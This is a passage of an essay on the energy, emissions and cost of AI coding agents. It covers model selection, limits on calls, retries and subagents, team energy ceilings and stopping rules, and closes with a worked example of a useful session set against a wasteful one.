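The best argument for efficiency is that companies will pursue it without a new law. The Green Software Foundation's *The Economics of Green and Efficient Agentic AI* points out that the waste behind a high bill, such as oversized models and unlimited retries, also uses electricity, so finance and sustainability staff can support the same changes. The article recommends stating the goal clearly, limiting planning, matching models and tools to the step, avoiding duplicated work, capping retries, and storing only useful material in the agent's memory. This advice is sensible, but the article gives no measured savings.

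Saving money and reducing energy use or emissions don't always go together. CLEER's estimates suggest that a cheaper model sometimes uses more energy, and a customer who waits for cleaner electricity usually pays the same price. A lower cost per task also gives a company a reason to buy more tasks, which is the starting point for critics of efficiency.

Hausfather argues in The Climate Brink that the source of the electricity matters more than restraint by users. He estimates that a year of his agent use takes about 1.1 MWh and emits 370 kg of CO2e at the US average. Largely clean power would cut those emissions by about 90%, as much as giving up nine-tenths of his use. He suggests avoiding frivolous use, but expects this to have little effect on total emissions because there are few heavy users.

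The 90% cut applies only to the electricity used to run the model. In the invented session, it would reduce 205 g to about 20 g. By Llopis-Garcia's figures, another 162 g comes from hardware, buildings and training. If the developer had already trained the model on an average grid, the session's total would fall by about half, from 367 g to about 180 g. Clean power is also limited. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues warn that data centres compete for it with countries that still lack enough renewable electricity for their own needs.

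Even so, Hausfather is probably right about the relative size of the two effects. But different people control them, because an engineer can't choose the provider's power supply and the provider can't tell which of the engineer's sessions are pointless. Hausfather also agrees with the critics about efficiency, noting that it has not reduced AI's total energy use even though AI chips do about 150 times as much arithmetic per joule as in 2016.

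Optimists argue that demand from AI will pay for new clean power and that AI will help cut emissions elsewhere. The Climate Leadership Council's *The Optimist's Case on AI and Climate* calls AI a powerful source of demand for clean energy, but concedes that US power-sector emissions will be higher over the next few years than without AI. MIT Sloan (2026) says that AI's emissions are immediate while the cuts it may enable are speculative and delayed, and calls for a meaningful carbon price. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a report for a campaign group, finds that most of the claimed climate benefits come from older kinds of AI, not from the generative models behind agents.

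The value of an agent's work might also justify its emissions. That is a much better argument than the electricity the agent replaces, such as a laptop's, which is usually small. At a carbon price of $200 a tonne, the session's 205 g would cost 4 cents, and even the highest estimate, 1,601 g, would cost 32 cents. An engineer on $60 an hour earns 32 cents in about 20 seconds. Almost any useful session is therefore worth more than its carbon cost, although a carbon price doesn't cover exhaust fumes in Memphis or a shortage of grid capacity.

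People disagree about which uses are worthwhile. Wiesner and colleagues would reserve computationally intensive reasoning for purposes such as cancer research and renewable energy, and restrict it for holiday planning, advertising and entertainment. Hausfather gives making axolotl-themed games with his daughter as an example of frivolous use of agents, but another parent might consider it the most worthwhile use that week.

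A cap or a tax needs no official list, but it favours whoever can pay. The problem is easier inside a company, because managers already decide what their staff should spend time on.

### From a task to a model

A team can make these decisions in order. The evidence behind them varies a great deal.

| Step | Decision | Evidence for savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the task need an agent? | Measured, mostly on simple tasks with small models |
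| 2 | Which model? | Mostly calculated |
| 3 | What limits on calls, retries and subagents? | Measured for subagents; a cap on calls can also lose successes |
| 4 | Where and when to run? | Simulated |
| 5 | What total to allow? | Advice only |
| 6 | When to stop? | Measured in money, on open models |

The first step is to try methods that could work in order of resource use, starting with a script, then a single model call, then one agent. Based on their tests on software tasks, Astekin and colleagues also recommend starting with a light set-up and adding agents only for a measured benefit. Energy use and running time were almost perfectly correlated in those tests (0.987), so a team can often rank the energy use of set-ups on one machine by timing them. The break-even rule then gives the success rate an agent needs to justify its extra energy.

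*Small is Sufficient* (2025) estimates that picking a suitably small model for each task would cut AI's total electricity use by 27.8%, or 31.9 TWh in 2025, with savings of between 1% and 98% depending on the task. The estimate is based on the popularity, size and efficiency of models, not on observations of users switching. Hausfather estimates that smaller models use five to seven times less energy per token for simple work, but he inferred that from prices.

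Starting with a small model and moving up after a failure can use more energy than starting with the large one. In the earlier example, the small model uses 300 Wh per session and solves 30% of bugs, and the large model uses 600 Wh. Trying the small model first uses an average of 300 Wh plus 70% of 600 Wh, or 720 Wh per bug. This saves energy only if the small model's success rate is higher than its energy use as a percentage of the large model's, which here is 50%. If the small model uses a sixth of the energy, a 17% success rate is enough. The calculation assumes that tests catch the failures.

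### Limits on calls, retries and subagents

The number of calls is the most important thing to limit. In *TurnCost* (2026), it accounted for 84% of the variation in the cost of coding runs, measured on a logarithmic scale, while the size of the tool results accounted for 4%. The typical tool result was only 118 to 286 tokens, so trimming it saved little. It is not yet known whether agents can make fewer calls without solving fewer tasks.

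A simple cap on run length can cut off runs that would have succeeded. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which capping runs at the 75th percentile of length traded off cost against the share of problems solved. A cap that cuts costs by 20% lowers the cost per solved problem only if the success rate falls by less than a fifth, which is 14 percentage points for an agent that solves 70% of problems.

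A cap is still useful against runaway sessions if it is high enough to affect only those. Smékal found that after one trial run, the cap had to be 1.9 times the predicted cost to cover 90% of the combinations of description and reasoning effort he tested. After ten trial runs, it still had to be 1.7 times the predicted cost. For the invented session, a cap of 1.9 times $5.72, or about $10.90, would stop the agent at about 160 calls and 1,300 Wh.

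Higher limits bring diminishing returns. *Codoku* (2026) reports that doubling GPT-5.6 Sol's limits on its programming puzzles, to two hours, $30 and 256 requests, helped the model solve only eight more of 54 puzzles.

The agent also needs to know how much of its budget it has used. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) added a running count of commands to each tool result, because without it agents tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. The paper did not separately measure how much the count saved.

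A retry uses about as many resources as the first attempt, so the number of retries also needs a limit. The Green Software Foundation advises capping retries and revising the prompt each time. This is only advice, but repeating an identical prompt is unlikely to help with a bug the model can't solve.

Subagents need a similar justification. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a pair, a planner and an executor, on tasks in business software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair completed 74.8% of tasks at $0.80 per task, and the single agent completed 72.7% at $0.56. Each additional success therefore cost about $11. On ERPNext, one of the platforms tested, the pair did better on 24 tasks, 13 of which the researchers had labelled hard, so a team could try reserving the planner for hard tasks.

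*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) suggests that part of the reported advantage of multi-agent teams comes from extra computation. When researchers gave a single agent and a team the same budget of reasoning tokens, the single agent matched or beat the team unless it had trouble using its context.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports a counterexample. A team of agents on an eight-billion-parameter model took 7.9 seconds per question, compared with 32.9 seconds for one agent on a model four times the size, and overall accuracy was comparable. Each subagent had a short context, so the team avoided re-reading a long history. Both setups ran on the same hardware, so the shorter time suggests lower energy use, but it isn't a measurement of energy.

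### Place, time and a total

Choosing where and when to run an agent matters only for work that can wait. In Yan and colleagues' simulation, a 24-hour deadline allowed large carbon savings, but most customers of a commercial provider can't choose the region for each call. The Green Software Foundation recommends queuing overnight and batch work for hours when electricity is cleaner. Gujral and colleagues warn that people can use these hours as an excuse to run more.

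Sufficiency enters the procedure when the team considers its total energy use. A team of 20 engineers, each running three sessions a day, uses about 9,000 kWh a year. If a new model halves the energy per session, the team can double its sessions and report a 50% efficiency gain while using the same total. Under a ceiling like CeRAI's, the team would declare 9,000 kWh in advance and have to explain any plan to exceed it. A stricter version would lower the ceiling to 4,500 kWh when the new model arrived.

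A spending limit allows more use whenever prices fall, and a limit on the number of sessions encourages longer ones. A team can avoid both problems by setting the limit in kilowatt-hours, calculated from its token counts of each type at fixed conversion rates.

A ceiling mainly limits the team's own share of the total. Other customers may use the capacity it frees, so only limits on data centres or power supplies can hold the total down.

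### When to stop

Coding agents often keep working after their patch is finished. Yang and colleagues analysed about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified and calculated what different stopping rules would have saved. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, mostly for further testing and cleanup. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of such runs in mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program. In 80% to 87% of those runs, the model submitted the patch it already had.

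Stopping as soon as the tests pass is risky, because the benchmark's hidden tests still failed in about 30% of those runs. Yang and colleagues therefore tried stopping only after the same patch had passed twice. On 386 new runs, this cut the cost by 22.8% and the share of problems solved by 1.0 percentage point. At a success rate of about 70%, that lowers the cost per solved problem by roughly 22%. But they had set a limit of 2 points in advance for the loss in solved problems, and the margin of error was too wide to rule out a larger loss.

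They break the loss down into three factors:

loss in success rate = share of runs stopped × share of those whose patch would have changed × net repairs per change

"Net repairs" are the later changes that fix a patch minus those that break one, as a share of all later changes. The rule lowered the success rate by 2.8 points in another program, SWE-agent, but by only 0.3 points across all mini-SWE-agent runs. The later changes were about equally useful in both, but SWE-agent changed its patch after the stopping point in 40% of stopped runs, compared with 10% for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they fixed, so stopping early raised the success rate by 0.9 points. A team can find the first two factors in its own logs, but it needs an independent check of the patches to measure net repairs.

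Instructing the agent to submit once the relevant tests passed was less effective, saving only 8.4%. When researchers asked the model at its first passing test whether to submit, it agreed in 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although its patch was already correct in most of the other cases. Software outside the model should therefore apply the rule. Yang and colleagues did not test commercial flagship models, and their cost figures include tokens at assumed prices but not the electricity used to run tests.

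Late calls use the most electricity because their context is longest. If the invented session stopped at call 82, it would make 18% fewer calls and use 27% less electricity, about 435 Wh instead of 600.

### Two uses of the same session

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and an engineer would need four hours to find the fault. A single call can't search the project and run the tests, so the task needs an agent. The smaller model from the earlier example would use more energy per fix, so the team picks the larger one. It sets a limit of $10.90 and allows one retry. The engineer is waiting, so the session runs immediately. The session counts towards the team's ceiling and stops when the same patch has passed twice.

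The agent saves working time here, but not electricity. Even with early stopping, it uses several times the 120 Wh that the engineer's laptop would use in four hours. One session and a ten-minute review cost about $16, so at a 70% success rate the agent pays off for any bug that would take the engineer more than about 22 minutes. This one would take four hours. The agent's emissions are also small compared with the harm of charging customers twice.

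Now suppose the team also runs a 100-call session every night to review the whole project and write a report that nobody reads. The report is correct every time, so the session uses 600 Wh per successful task, compared with 857 Wh per fixed bug. By that measure, it is the more efficient use. Over a year, the sessions use 219 kWh, emit about 75 kg of CO2e and cost about $2,100.

The first step of the procedure would have ruled out the nightly session, because the team's test software already lists any failures each morning. If the engineers want a failure explained, a single call that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500 uses about 5 Wh at Couch's rates. Fifty such calls a year would use 0.25 kWh. Halving the nightly session's energy per token would save about 110 kWh a year, and cancelling the session would save all 219 kWh.
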